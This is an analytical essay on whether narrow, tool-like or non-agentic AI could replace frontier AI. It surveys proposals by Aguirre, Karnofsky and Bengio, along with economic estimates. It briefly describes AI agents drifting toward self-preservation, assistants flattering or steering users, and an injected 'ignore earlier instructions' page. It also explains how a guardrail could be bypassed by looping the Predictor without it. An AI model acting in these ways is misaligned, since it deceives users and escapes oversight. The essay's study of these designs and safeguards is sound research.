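Anti-personnel mines explode when someone steps on or comes near them, and they can kill civilians decades after a war. In the 1990s campaigners argued that armies hardly needed them. A 1996 study for the International Committee of the Red Cross reviewed 26 conflicts since 1940 and concluded that the harm the mines did far outweighed their limited military value. The same year, 15 retired American commanders, including Norman Schwarzkopf, who had led the coalition forces in the 1991 Gulf War, urged President Clinton in an open letter to support a ban.

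The 1997 treaty banned only anti-personnel mines that the victim sets off. Armies could still use anti-vehicle mines, mines that a soldier detonates on seeing an enemy, fences and artillery to slow an attack. For most governments the weapon therefore had a low V and a fairly good substitute, and few had hostile armies on their borders.

Governments that expected to need the mines stayed out of the treaty or joined late. The United States refused to sign without an exception for South Korea and other changes. In 1998 Clinton said it would join by 2006 if the Pentagon found suitable alternatives, a condition similar to the one his predecessor had placed on phasing out CFCs. President George W. Bush abandoned that goal in 2004. Russia, China, India, Pakistan and both Koreas also stayed out. Finland, which has a long border with Russia, waited until 2012 to join and planned replacement weapons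 first.

The stigma reached companies and investors, which did not need mines for defense, as well as governments. Motorola promised to keep its components out of mines after Human Rights Watch publicized its role, and in 2002 Norway's sovereign wealth fund excluded a Singaporean manufacturer from its investments.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 convinced some members of the Ottawa Treaty, which bans antipersonnel mines, that a substitute that had seemed adequate in peacetime no longer was. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia or its ally Belarus, left the treaty between December 2025 and February 2026. Their governments said they needed every available means of defense. About 160 countries remain members.

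### Which reading survives

An industry or weapon can become stigmatized without a cheap substitute. Britons condemned the slave trade while buying more sugar every year, and Americans condemned saloons although nobody had managed to replace them. Landmines are a weaker example because armies had partial substitutes for them.

The claim that stigma requires a cheap substitute also fails to explain how stigma becomes law, unless "substitute" includes anything that makes a ban easier to accept. Slave owners received money, most armies gave up a weapon they rarely needed, and many supporters of Prohibition didn't drink. Calling all of these substitutes, like calling abstinence a substitute for smoking, would make the term so broad that almost anything would qualify. It is more useful to say that compensation and low need can each partly take the place of a substitute.

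Substitutes seem to matter most for whether a law lasts. Prohibition deprived millions of people of alcohol every week, and they could buy it illegally or vote for repeal. British sugar buyers paid more for 11 years before Parliament gave in to free trade. The ban on the slave trade survived, but by the 1840s the planters, who had lost most from abolition, had little political influence, while Dissenters often held the balance of power between the main parties. Political power can therefore keep a law in place when its supporters have no cheap substitute to offer.

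This evidence best fits the view that a cheap substitute helps stigmatization but isn't required. Still, three famous campaigns can't show how often campaigns fail for lack of a substitute. Those that failed early for that reason are less likely to be remembered, so the well-known cases probably make success without a substitute look easier than it is.

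## What narrow, tool-like and non-agentic AI are

Critics of the companies building the most powerful AI have suggested narrow AI, tool AI and non-agentic AI as replacements. Critics of coal could similarly point to wind turbines and solar panels, and critics of cigarettes eventually had vapes. Narrow AI works in only one domain, tool AI stays under human direction, and non-agentic AI answers or predicts without pursuing goals. People often use the terms interchangeably, but a system can fit one definition without fitting the others.

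### What the substitutes would replace

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the companies building them. A general-purpose system can do many kinds of work, including some that its developers didn't train it for. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known examples. A model leaves the frontier when better ones appear, even though it works as well as before. Unlike cigarettes, which are still cigarettes decades after they were made, the systems that a campaign against frontier AI targets therefore change over time.

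Superintelligence is AI that outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, and some researchers define it more strictly. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, describes it as a system more capable than large organizations of humans. The physicist Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced technology. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he reserves the word for AI that surpasses humanity's combined expertise. He uses "full AGI" (artificial general intelligence) for a system that can do roughly all intellectual work at or above expert level without help. By the first definition above, full AGI would already be superintelligence.

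A substitute for today's frontier AI has to replace a product people use every day. Nobody uses superintelligence yet, so giving it up would mean giving up expected benefits, such as new medicines.

### Narrow AI

A narrow AI system is built for one task or domain and needs retraining before it can do anything else. Aguirre also describes its range of abilities as about as predictable as that of ordinary software. A top chess program makes moves that no human could foresee, but it only plays chess. OpenAI trained GPT-4 to generate text, but it learned to do things that its developers neither intended nor predicted.

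A simple training task doesn't make a system narrow. Aguirre argues that language models need many different abilities to predict text well, because the text comes from so many kinds of work. He is answering people who call these models narrow because they only predict the next word.

Narrow systems can be very powerful. Some beat the best human players at Go, chess and poker. Some, such as bots that bid in auctions, also act without supervision. A narrow system can be dangerous, as one that designed nerve agents would be. Limiting a system to one domain protects people from unexpected abilities, but not from the dangers of the domain itself.

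### Tool AI

The idea of tool AI goes back to a 2012 critique by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. He thought the Singularity Institute, which studied the danger of AI with goals of its own, had neglected a safer design. An agent works out which action would best achieve some aim and then takes it. A tool makes the same calculation but shows the result to a person, who decides what to do. Google Maps, one of his examples, finds the fastest route but doesn't drive the car.

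This division works well for a driving route, because a driver can check the route against what they know of the roads, but less well when the plan is too complicated to check. A manager who always follows a program's advice has handed over the decisions, even though the program never acts.

The engineer Eric Drexler proposed another arrangement in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected AI to develop as a large collection of services, each doing a limited task such as translating a document or designing a circuit. Some services would develop other services. Together they could do anything a single general AI could, but no one system would need broad, long-term goals. Unlike Karnofsky's proposal, which limits what a system does with its plans, Drexler's limits each system's task without limiting how capable the whole collection can become.

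Aguirre defines tool AI as AI that does not combine high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence. Autonomy is how independently a system acts, generality is the range of tasks it can do, and intelligence is how well it does them. He would forbid only systems that have all three to a high degree. He argues that only humans now have that combination, and that machines with it could replace people wholesale.

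People keep some advantage over an AI system that lacks autonomy, generality or intelligence. A superhuman Go program that plays unsupervised can't use its skill to earn money or copy itself to another computer. A brilliant general adviser that only answers questions depends on people to carry out its ideas. An assistant that books flights and fills in forms unsupervised, but reasons no better than an average person, makes mistakes that people can notice and correct. This last advantage is the weakest, because thousands of copies working at once would be hard to supervise.

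Aguirre would permit these systems even though they carry risks. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, the web version of the essay's ninth chapter, says that systems with two of the properties are riskier than systems with one and would take major efforts to manage. Aguirre contrasts a chainsaw with a pet tiger to show that a tool can be dangerous without being inherently unsafe.

Aguirre also wants "meaningful human control", which means that people make the important decisions and any part of the system that acts independently comes with a guarantee. The guarantee would state the probability of failure and give a reason to believe it, as engineers do in other fields where failures kill people. Ideally the reason would be a mathematical proof, for example that a person can always shut the system down. Programmers can already prove simple properties of short programs, but Aguirre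 calls extending this to AI a very ambitious project. His examples of tool AI include advanced coding assistants, which don't come with any such guarantee. Tool AI that meets his strict definition therefore mostly doesn't exist yet, though products that fit Karnofsky's looser one are already on sale.

Tool AI would also cause some of the same harms as frontier AI. Aguirre lists help with making weapons, impersonation, lost jobs and manipulation among the risks that would remain. A close substitute may do some of the same damage, as with the bisphenol S in thermal paper.

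### Training a predictor that has no stake in the outcome

Tool AI relies on people to keep it in check, whereas Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, wants to build a system that has no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he co-wrote, proposes a design called Scientist AI. The paper argues that agents are selected for self-preservation, which brings them into conflict with people. Training AI to imitate people may be no safer, because people are agents too. The two main parts of Scientist AI are a world model, which generates theories to explain the world, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions.

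*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) explains how to train the Predictor, the part that answers questions. Ordinary language models learn to continue text that people wrote, and may pick up the aims expressed in it. The new method would first relabel the data, marking each record as either a fact, such as a measurement or a proven theorem, or an act of communication. If a record states that the Flat Earth Society claimed in 2025 that the Earth accelerates upward, the Predictor would learn that someone made the claim, not that the claim is true. Similarly, a story in which a robot begs not to be switched off would be evidence about what an author wrote, and the Predictor would have no reason to imitate the robot.

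The next step is to train the Predictor to answer questions of the form "given x, how likely is y?" The target is the Bayesian posterior, which is found by starting with a broad range of possible explanations, giving simpler ones more weight, and then adjusting the weights by how well each one fits the data. Nobody can calculate this exactly for a huge dataset, so training would instead use a score that reaches zero only when the Predictor matches the posterior on every question.

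Most text consists of claims that nobody has verified. Given a record that an author wrote a claim, the Predictor must also estimate whether the claim is true, because its truth is one possible reason the author wrote it. A second model, the Explainer, generates other possible reasons. The Predictor can then average its answer over several sets of explanations, which people can read afterward.

Finally, nothing in training may depend on what happens after the Predictor gives an answer. Training a chat assistant breaks this rule, because its developers reward answers that human raters like, and one result is flattery. The Predictor may forecast the effects of its own answers, as when a published price forecast moves a market, but training never rewards it for causing one effect instead of another. Developers also can't choose between versions by comparing their results in use. If they record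 what happened, the record becomes another observation in a new model's training data. Bengio and colleagues call such a Predictor "disinterested".

They illustrate the idea with a marker that moves one step left or right along a number line. Releasing a forecast of "right" can make a move to the right more likely, so a Predictor with a hidden aim could push the marker toward 5 by choosing its forecasts. Under their formal condition, a Predictor must treat equally likely futures alike, so its forecasts on one side of 0 must mirror those on the other, and at 0 it must give left and right the same probability. This rules out a Predictor steering toward 5, which would favor right at 0, but not one steering toward 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. The condition therefore excludes many hidden aims, but not all. It applies to the training process rather than to each Predictor, since a half-trained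 Predictor will make lopsided mistakes.

### The program that acts on the predictions

The Predictor only returns probabilities. A separate program, the Scaffold, uses them according to rules that people write and audit. Before releasing an answer, the Scaffold gets the Predictor's probability of a particular harm if it releases the answer and if it doesn't. If these are 2 in 1,000 and 1 in 1,000, for example, releasing the answer would roughly double the odds of harm. The Scaffold withholds the answer if that increase exceeds a limit set by people, who also choose which harms to check for. A Predictor used in this way is called a Guardrail.

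The Scaffold also handles tool calls, such as searching a database or running a simulation, and may call a tool only to make the current answer more accurate. The system labels new documents as it labels training data before the Predictor uses them, so if a web page contains the text "ignore earlier instructions", the Predictor receives it as a statement on the page, not as a command. If a learned component chooses the tools, its objective must be a more accurate answer, not some effect on the world.

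This arrangement puts the system's aims in code that people can read. But the Scaffold relies on the Predictor to judge the Predictor's own answers, so it would approve dangerous answers from a Predictor that underestimates harm. Most of the safety argument is an attempt to show that training is unlikely to produce such a Predictor.

Bengio and colleagues consider harms that would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a Predictor screens the replies of a mental-health chatbot. Seriously harming 100 healthy users might take 100 wrong approvals per user, or 10,000 in all. Suppose that, among Predictors with the same overall error, 1% would make any given one of these mistakes. If the mistakes were independent, the share making all of them would be 0.01 to the power of 10,000, which is a decimal point followed by 19,999 zeros and a 1. The general result is

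P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

P(dangerous) is the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor. Before training, some share of the Predictors at each level of error is dangerous, and R is the largest of these shares. C is the most that training can multiply such a share. The argument is that C should be small because training never rewards consequences and so gives dangerous Predictors no advantage.

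The proof is short, but its value depends on two quantities that they concede nobody can compute directly. The theorem doesn't assume that mistakes are independent, but the reassuring number in the example does. If a single misunderstanding of what counts as harm caused all 10,000 mistakes, the dangerous share would be as large as the share of Predictors with that misunderstanding. They answer that such a misunderstanding would clash with the rest of the data and raise the Predictor's error. That is plausible, but only experiments could show by how much.

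### What researchers have built so far

The 2026 paper reports no experiments and leaves testing to future work. It lists what the labeling step must achieve but doesn't give a finished method. The closest thing to a prototype it cites is a 2022 system for learning which causal structures probably explain a dataset. Its accuracy claims hold only with enough data and computing power. The safety argument doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or several Predictors interacting. Bengio and colleagues also concede that a Predictor might contain information that never appears in its readable explanations.

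A credible estimate of when a substitute will be ready, such as DuPont's five-year forecast for CFC substitutes, can help a campaign before the substitute exists. Bengio and colleagues describe a replacement in detail but don't say when it might be ready. Narrow AI doesn't need such an estimate because people already use it every day.

### Where the definitions disagree

The table applies the three definitions to five systems. The most useful cases are the ones where the answers differ.

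| System | Narrow? | A tool? | Non-agentic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-structure model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weather model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chat assistant without tools | No | Yes, in Karnofsky's sense | Disputed |
| Coding agent | No | Depends on supervision | No |
| Predictor in a loop with a program that acts | No | Depends on the program | The Predictor is, the whole system isn't |

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, predicts a protein's shape from the sequence of its building blocks and does nothing else. A biologist decides how to use the result, and the model learned from structures that scientists had already worked out. It fits every definition of narrow, tool-like and non-agentic AI, so someone who praises it as an alternative to frontier AI could have any of these restrictions in mind.

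A weather model such as GraphCast, also from Google DeepMind, predicts the atmosphere six hours ahead, then uses that forecast as the starting point for the next six hours. This loop doesn't make it an agent, because the model doesn't act on the world between steps. People may leave a city because of its forecasts, but the forecasts can't affect the weather.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) says that agents differ from earlier generative AI because they can act, with direct effects on their environment. By that test, a chat assistant without tools isn't an agent, because it only produces text. The paper on the Predictor is stricter, because it is concerned with how training shapes the answers. An assistant trained to please its raters may learn to steer its users, and a user who follows its advice can do almost anything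 the assistant might have done with tools. Removing a system's tools makes it more passive but doesn't remove any goals it has learned.

A coding agent writes a program, runs it, reads the error messages and tries again. Coding is a broader domain than it sounds, because software can send email, move money or train another AI. The agent counts as tool AI if a programmer approves each important step. If the same model works unsupervised for days at an expert level, it comes close to the combination that Aguirre would forbid. The difference may be a single setting that the customer controls, so a regulator would have to consider how people use the model as well as how its developers built it.

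### The looped predictor

The last case is the hardest for non-agentic AI. Suppose someone writes a short program to win an election. The program lists possible actions and asks the Predictor how likely victory is after each. If the answers are 20%, 35% and 60%, it takes the third action, adds the result to its next question and starts again. The program and the Predictor together form an agent, even though the Predictor has no goal concerning the election and does not skew its estimates. A more accurate Predictor makes this agent more effective.

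Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the whole system may be agentic even if the Predictor is not, and they leave the safety of such systems to later work. Their design still has two advantages over an ordinary agent. The goal is in the program, where an auditor can read it, and the Guardrail can reject dangerous actions. But anyone with a copy of the Predictor can write their own program and leave out the Guardrail, so the developer would have to control access to the Predictor as well as train it properly.

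Smokers could cover the ventilation holes in the filters of "light" cigarettes, but they would find a cap on nicotine in the tobacco itself harder to get around. A non-agentic Predictor is more like the ventilated filter, because a user can undo the restriction without changing the model itself. Narrow AI is more like the capped tobacco, since no program wrapped around a protein model will enable it to run a company.

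*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* also proposes using Scientist AI as a guardrail that checks what more agentic AI systems are about to do. In that role it would supplement frontier AI instead of replacing it, and might make the agents easier to justify.

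## How much of frontier AI's value narrower systems could supply

Researchers can estimate what share of cigarette use vaping could replace by counting how many smokers switch. The share of frontier AI's value that narrower systems could supply depends first on which systems a campaign asks people to give up.

### Giving up future AI or present AI

A campaign against superintelligence would leave ChatGPT and its competitors on sale, so nobody would have to work differently. But if the campaign targeted today's general-purpose agents, it would take away products companies already pay for, and users would notice within hours.

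Superintelligence may still be hard to give up. Suppose someone values today's AI at 100 and superintelligence at 1,000, but thinks they have only a 20% chance of living to benefit from superintelligence. Its expected value to them is 200, twice the value of today's AI. Someone with an incurable disease might value it much more. People who doubt that superintelligence is possible would value it at close to zero, and they may also see little harm to prevent.

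Waiting may also preserve much of the value. On the Keep The Future Human site, Aguirre argues that humanity can build superintelligence later, once it can do so safely, and that almost everyone would still benefit. That is reasonable for people who expect to live another 50 years, but people who die in the meantime would miss out.

If the stigma covered only superintelligence, users would also still have a product that gets cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold each year, even if spending on computers stops growing. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and slightly less than $1,000 in ten. They expect today's abilities to become a commodity even if the best models stop improving, except in contests such as cyber-defense, where each side needs a model as good as the other's.

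As today's AI gets cheaper, people would still gain a lot from it without superintelligence, which weakens one objection to giving superintelligence up. Harmful uses such as scams and cyberattacks also get cheaper, so campaigners worried about them would have less reason to leave present systems alone.

### The case that little would be lost

Aguirre argues that without superintelligence "we may lose surprisingly little" of AI's benefit. He says people have barely begun to use the systems that exist. Some of the best systems for particular tasks, such as recognizing speech or modeling scientific data, are narrow and need far less computing power than he would allow. He would also combine limited AI components with ordinary software to make systems that could do many kinds of work while people monitored each part.

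Medicine is his main example. He would give biologists and chemists better tools instead of building "a server farm full of a million digital geniuses". He concedes that cures would take longer and calls this "a real cost", but he thinks new medicines would be of little use in a society that AI had helped to wreck.

Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote a scenario called the Tool AI Pathway for the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies. They imagined a society that develops powerful AI with limited agency, designed to assist people, and asked whether such AI could deliver many of the benefits that others expect from AGI. They interviewed experts and revised the text after several rounds of comments. The institute also posted forecasting questions about the scenario's milestones.

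Aguirre was one of the experts consulted on the scenario, so it doesn't independently confirm his view. Joel Leibo, who co-wrote Genewein's report, was also consulted, though the institute says that nobody listed should be taken as endorsing the result. A scenario can show that a future is internally consistent, but it doesn't measure how much people would lose. Erkers discussed the trade-off between safety and speed in *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI* (2025), a podcast from the Future of Life Institute, which Aguirre heads.

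### Why agents may outcompete tools

The best-known argument against relying on tools is *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the independent researcher Gwern. It begins with Amdahl's law, under which speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the other steps take up more of the total time. If a human supervisor accounts for half the time a trading program takes to make each decision, speeding up the program can at most double the speed of decisions.

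Chess shows how the human role can shrink. When players first teamed up with chess programs, they chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later they picked among the moves it suggested. From about 2007, human errors decided more and more games, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square. Gwern expects people who supervise AI to lose the skill to check it, much as drivers who follow a navigation app lose the skill to check its directions.

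Genewein and colleagues see similar pressure across the economy. As AI makes most mental work cheap, the tasks that still need people become bottlenecks, so companies have more reason to automate them. Customers add to this pressure. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that AI companies are making their systems more agentic because users want that.

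How much this argument matters depends on whether users need to save labor or to be fast. Suppose a programmer needs eight hours to write a piece of software. An AI system writes it in 10 minutes, and the programmer then spends two hours checking it. This supervised tool saves 5 hours and 50 minutes, about 74% of the 7 hours and 50 minutes that an unsupervised agent would save. But the tool takes 13 times as long as the agent to deliver the software, which may matter more to a company racing a competitor. If the AI became twice as fast, the tool would deliver only five minutes sooner, and the agent would be 25 times as fast as the tool.

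Much of the value of speed comes from beating competitors, as with fluorinated ski wax. A trading firm would therefore lose much less if a rule made every firm keep a person in charge than if it slowed down alone. Gwern's economic argument is a strong reason to expect companies to abandon tool AIs voluntarily, but a weaker reason to think society would lose much by requiring companies to use them.

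Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can decide which data to learn from, how long to think about a question and which experiment to run next. In a medical trial, for example, researchers who shift patients toward the treatments that are hardest to assess can learn more from the same number of patients. Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent can never be worse than the best tool, because an agent that finds no use for its actions can stop taking them.

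The proof assumes that an agent has enough data to learn when not to act. It also compares the best possible systems, which may not be the ones companies can build. Many of the actions Gwern lists happen inside a computation, such as choosing which part of an image to examine closely, and a system that only answers questions can do the same. Choosing and running experiments in the world is harder to do with non-agentic AI, so a ban on agents would probably slow research more than it would reduce the quality of answers.

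### An economic estimate of the loss

To quantify the disagreement, Sytsma (2025) modeled the economy from 2025 to 2045 under two scenarios in the RAND report *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*. In "Tool World", AI makes workers and researchers more productive but never replaces them. In "Agent World", AI does jobs by itself, and companies can run as many copies as their computers allow. He ran the model 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities.

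On average the economy grew by 1.8% a year without AI, 2.0% with tools and 5.8% with agents. By 2045 tools had raised output 3% above its level without AI, while agents had raised it 268%. The gain from tools was therefore about 1% of the gain from agents, which is hard to reconcile with Aguirre's claim that little would be lost.

The average gap is larger than the gap in most runs because the economy grew explosively in a few of them. The median growth rate in Agent World was 4.6%. After 20 years at that rate, an economy would be about 1.65 times as large as one growing at 2.0%, whereas the average ratio in the simulations was 3.55.

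Much of the remaining gap follows from how Sytsma defined the two worlds. He calls Agent World's lead unsurprising, because the supply of human workers limits growth only in Tool World. He assumes that a tool raises a researcher's output by between 10% and 90%, so his model excludes a tool that triples it. Evidence for such tools would support Aguirre. Sytsma describes several inputs for Agent World as highly speculative, including how many AI workers a given amount of computing power can support. He also assumes that developers have made the agents safe, which critics of frontier AI doubt.

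The largest gains came when AI made up at least 90% of the research workforce, and partial automation brought much smaller ones. Most of the value in dispute therefore comes from systems that could replace human researchers almost completely. By this measure, a campaign against superintelligence would give up much more value than one against today's agents.

Sytsma also estimates that, to justify staying with tools until 2045, the benefits his model omits, such as greater safety, would have to be worth 1.2 to 2.8 times current annual output, depending on attitudes to risk. If an AI catastrophe would destroy the equivalent of 50 years' output, staying with tools would have to cut its probability by 2.4 to 5.6 percentage points to be worthwhile. People who think the risk is much smaller than that would prefer agents.

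### Protein structures and weather forecasts

Specialized systems are strongest where scientists have a lot of reliable data and can tell whether an answer is right. Biologists once needed months or years of laboratory work to find a protein's shape, but AlphaFold's developers have now published predicted shapes for more than 200 million proteins. A general agent that needs a protein's shape does best by running AlphaFold or a similar program.

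Weather forecasting has the same advantages, because every forecast can be checked against the actual weather. In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running its own AI model every day alongside its conventional one, which simulates the physics of the atmosphere. The center says the AI model is up to 20% more accurate on some measures and uses about a thousandth of the energy. Giving up chatbots would not make these forecasts worse.

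Even with a replacement share near 1 for these tasks, narrow AI might not be able to replace general AI in science as a whole. Finding a drug also involves reading papers, proposing causes of disease and planning experiments, which AlphaFold doesn't do. Genewein and colleagues mention a system in which several AI agents propose and compare hypotheses about new uses for existing drugs. Scientists could do that work themselves with the help of narrow tools, but more slowly.

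General systems may also eventually take over the tasks that narrow systems do now. *Tool Use and "AI Scientists"* (2026) describes a view, seldom stated outright, that AI will make much conventional scientific modeling obsolete, either by writing its own simulations or by reasoning without them. So far, AlphaFold and the weather models don't support that view, because they still beat general models at their own tasks.

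### How general models overtook special ones in mathematics

Specialized systems can lose their lead quickly, as happened in mathematics. In July 2024, two specialized Google DeepMind programs, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high school students. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language. A year later, general language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of that year's six problems, working from the problems in ordinary language.

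By September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a general model, had scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. Epoch AI, which runs the test, then declared that tier saturated. Genewein and colleagues list, among other recent feats, a single batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many with proofs written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

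A campaigner who cited AlphaProof in 2024 as a substitute for general AI would have been out of date within a year. The share of frontier AI's value that narrower systems could supply can therefore fall as frontier AI improves, even if the narrower systems get no worse. Solar power could catch up with coal more easily because electricity from coal hardly improves from year to year.

Mathematicians would lose much less under a rule against agents than under a rule against general models that left them only narrow AI. They could still use tool AI, since a strong general model that only answers questions could solve most of these problems, and Lean lets people verify a proof without trusting the model that wrote it.

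### Software and the demand for agents

The demand for AI that acts is clearest in software. One of Genewein's examples is the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in less than two weeks. With a general system that could only suggest code, programmers would have had to paste it in, run it and report each error.

Agents also bring in a lot of money. Reuters reported in August 2026 that Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, had annualized revenue of more than $65 billion. That figure covers all of Anthropic's products, so it is an upper limit on its revenue from coding agents.

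*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) measured demand across companies by studying 177,436 tools that developers had published for AI agents. The tools all use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect a language model to files, websites and other programs. Some only let an agent read or analyze information, while others let it act, for example by editing a file or sending an email.

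Between November 2024 and February 2026, tools for taking action rose from 27% to 65% of downloads. Software and other IT work accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of downloads. Tools that work in open settings, such as a web browser, rose from 41% to 50% of downloads, and nearly all of those downloads were of tools for taking action. The number of packages that let an agent make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

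Demand for agents is growing fast, but it is concentrated in one field. Computing and mathematical jobs employ 1.8% of the world's workers and account for 92% of the downloads. Chatbots are used more widely. Tasks from those jobs made up 36% of conversations on Anthropic's Claude website in November 2025, and people also used it for education, office work and the arts. A stigma on agents alone would at present affect mostly programmers and leave most other uses of AI in place.

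Stein acknowledges that downloads are an imperfect measure of use. A developer may download a tool only to try it once, and companies also use private tools, which the study's data don't include. The sample also leans toward software developers, but IT tools still made up about 80% of use on another platform that recorded actual use.

Stein also cites a survey in which 68% of organizations using agents restricted them, typically to ten steps or fewer before a person stepped in. This suggests closely supervised AI already supplies much of the value companies get from agents. The limits may also reflect mistrust of today's models, in which case companies will loosen them as the models improve.

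### Public services

Public services are a harder case for narrow AI, because much of their work is reading and writing. In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a preprint about policing, Relins and Birks (2026) recommend that agencies use a narrow tool wherever one is viable. They admit that in many cases none will be, because the agency may lack suitable training data, the task may be too new or the tool may cost too much to develop.

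Relins and Birks prefer narrow tools because building one forces developers to answer safety questions. A team that trains a program to match faces must define a correct match, collect examples and measure errors, so it can compare error rates between ethnic groups. A police force can ask a general model to summarize a witness statement without doing any of this, and there is no agreed measure of a good summary. They don't claim that narrow tools are always safe, and they cite the poor record of some in criminal justice.

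They also doubt that human review can make general models safe for this work. An officer who reads a score from a narrow tool can add facts that the tool lacked. But to find an omission in a general model's fluent summary, the officer has to read the original documents, which is the work the model was supposed to save. They therefore think a police force cannot fully achieve both the promised savings and proper oversight.

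This problem affects tool AI as well as agents. If real supervision takes nearly as long as doing the work, a system that stays under human direction will save little time. Programmers can check work more easily by running the program, but Relins and Birks cite research in which code that passed its automatic tests was often still unfit for use.

The British government estimates that fully digitizing public services, largely through AI, could save more than £45 billion a year. If Relins and Birks are right, part of that saving depends on relaxing oversight, so agencies would lose less by giving up general models than the estimate implies. Relins and Birks recommend pausing the use of general models in police operations until researchers have evidence about how the models perform there. For many tasks, a pause would mean returning to human work, because no narrow tool exists.

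### What narrow systems cost

A narrow system is often cheap to run but expensive to create, because it needs labeled data and specialist engineers, and each new task requires another system. A general model may need only a written instruction to take on a new task, which is a large part of its appeal to an agency with little money and many small tasks.

Suppose a narrow tool costs $200,000 to build and 0.1 cents per document to run, while a general model costs nothing to set up and 2 cents per document. The narrow tool is cheaper only for an agency with more than about 10.5 million documents. If the running costs of both fell fourfold each year and the build cost stayed the same, the break-even point after two years would be about 168 million documents. Falling prices can make general models more attractive even when narrow ones get cheaper just as quickly, because the narrow tool then saves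 less money per document to offset the cost of building it.

Developers can take a small general language model and train it further for one job, such as sorting customer complaints. Researchers at the chip maker Nvidia argued in 2025 that a small model costs 10 to 30 times less to run than a large one. They estimated that small models could handle 40% to 70% of the requests that three open-source agents sent to large models. Much of an agent's work is routine, so it could call a large model only for the difficult parts.

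These models can replace frontier AI for some users, but Relins and Birks would not count them as narrow. They classify any system built on a general model as general, even if its task seems limited, because it keeps the model's biases and its tendency to invent plausible answers. For someone worried about superintelligence, however, a small model trained to sort complaints poses little danger. Many small models are trained on text that larger models generated, so they may improve more slowly if companies stop building larger ones.

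### Three uses in the threshold model

The table applies the threshold model to three current uses of AI. Each actor's value for the best available AI system for the task is set to 100, so the same number can represent different amounts of money in different rows. The replacement shares and switching costs are rough estimates made for this reference, and the brackets give the range for each share. The last column is the weight an actor would have to give to the harm of general AI before supporting a restriction.

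| Use and substitute | Replacement share (estimate) | Switching cost (estimate) | Harm needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather forecasting, with a specialized model | 1.0 (0.95–1.0) | 2 | 2 |
| Software, with an assistant whose every important step a programmer approves | 0.6 (0.4–0.8) | 10 | 50 |
| Police paperwork, with narrow tools | 0.2 (0.1–0.4) | 15 | 95 |

The share for weather is 1 because a specialized model is already the best system for forecasting. The small switching cost accounts for staff losing a chatbot that helps them write up forecasts.

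In the earlier software example, a supervised assistant saves 74% as much labor as an unsupervised agent. The estimate here is lower because a supervised assistant can't work through the night, and one programmer can supervise only a few at a time. The survey of restricted agents is a reason not to set the estimate much lower still. A share of 0.8 would reduce the harm needed to 30, and a share of 0.4 would raise it to 70.

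For police paperwork, narrow tools can recognize handwriting or match records, but none can draft a report on whatever subject is needed. If narrow tools could supply only 0.1 of frontier AI's value of 100, they would provide 10 at a cost of 15, and the force would do better to use no AI and lose the full 100.

That row assumes the general model is as useful as its promoters say. If officers had to check every summary properly, the model might be worth only 30 to the force. Narrow tools would then supply 6 of that at a cost of 15, so the force would do without AI, and a harm of 30 would be enough to justify a restriction. In police work, better evidence about how little a supervised model saves could help a campaign more than a better substitute.

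For software companies, competition matters more. Suppose 25 of the 40 that a company loses by switching to the supervised assistant comes from falling behind other companies. If a rule bound all of them, each would lose only 15 in value and 10 in switching costs, so the harm needed to justify switching would drop from 50 to 25. But a company that expects foreign competitors to ignore the rule would still need to see a harm of nearly 50.

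## Whether the public, firms and states would accept narrower AI as the alternative

Campaigners against superintelligence already present narrower AI as the alternative, much as climate activists point to wind and solar power. The campaigners against superintelligence disagree about what to condemn and what to allow, and it is unclear whether voters, companies or governments would accept the alternatives they propose.

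### What campaigners condemn and what they would allow

Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist at the University of New Mexico, has called for stigma more bluntly than most. In September 2025 he told the National Conservatism conference in Washington that artificial superintelligence (ASI) would ruin education, work, marriage and religion even if it didn't kill everyone. Miller (2025), in *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week*, asks for strict laws and treaties, and for "a global campaign to stigmatize and ostracize anyone trying to build ASI".

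Miller approved of some AI in the same talk. He advises Keeper, a start-up that uses "narrow, domain-specific AI" to match people who want to marry and have children. He therefore has both a moral objection to superintelligence and a small stake in a product his campaign would spare.

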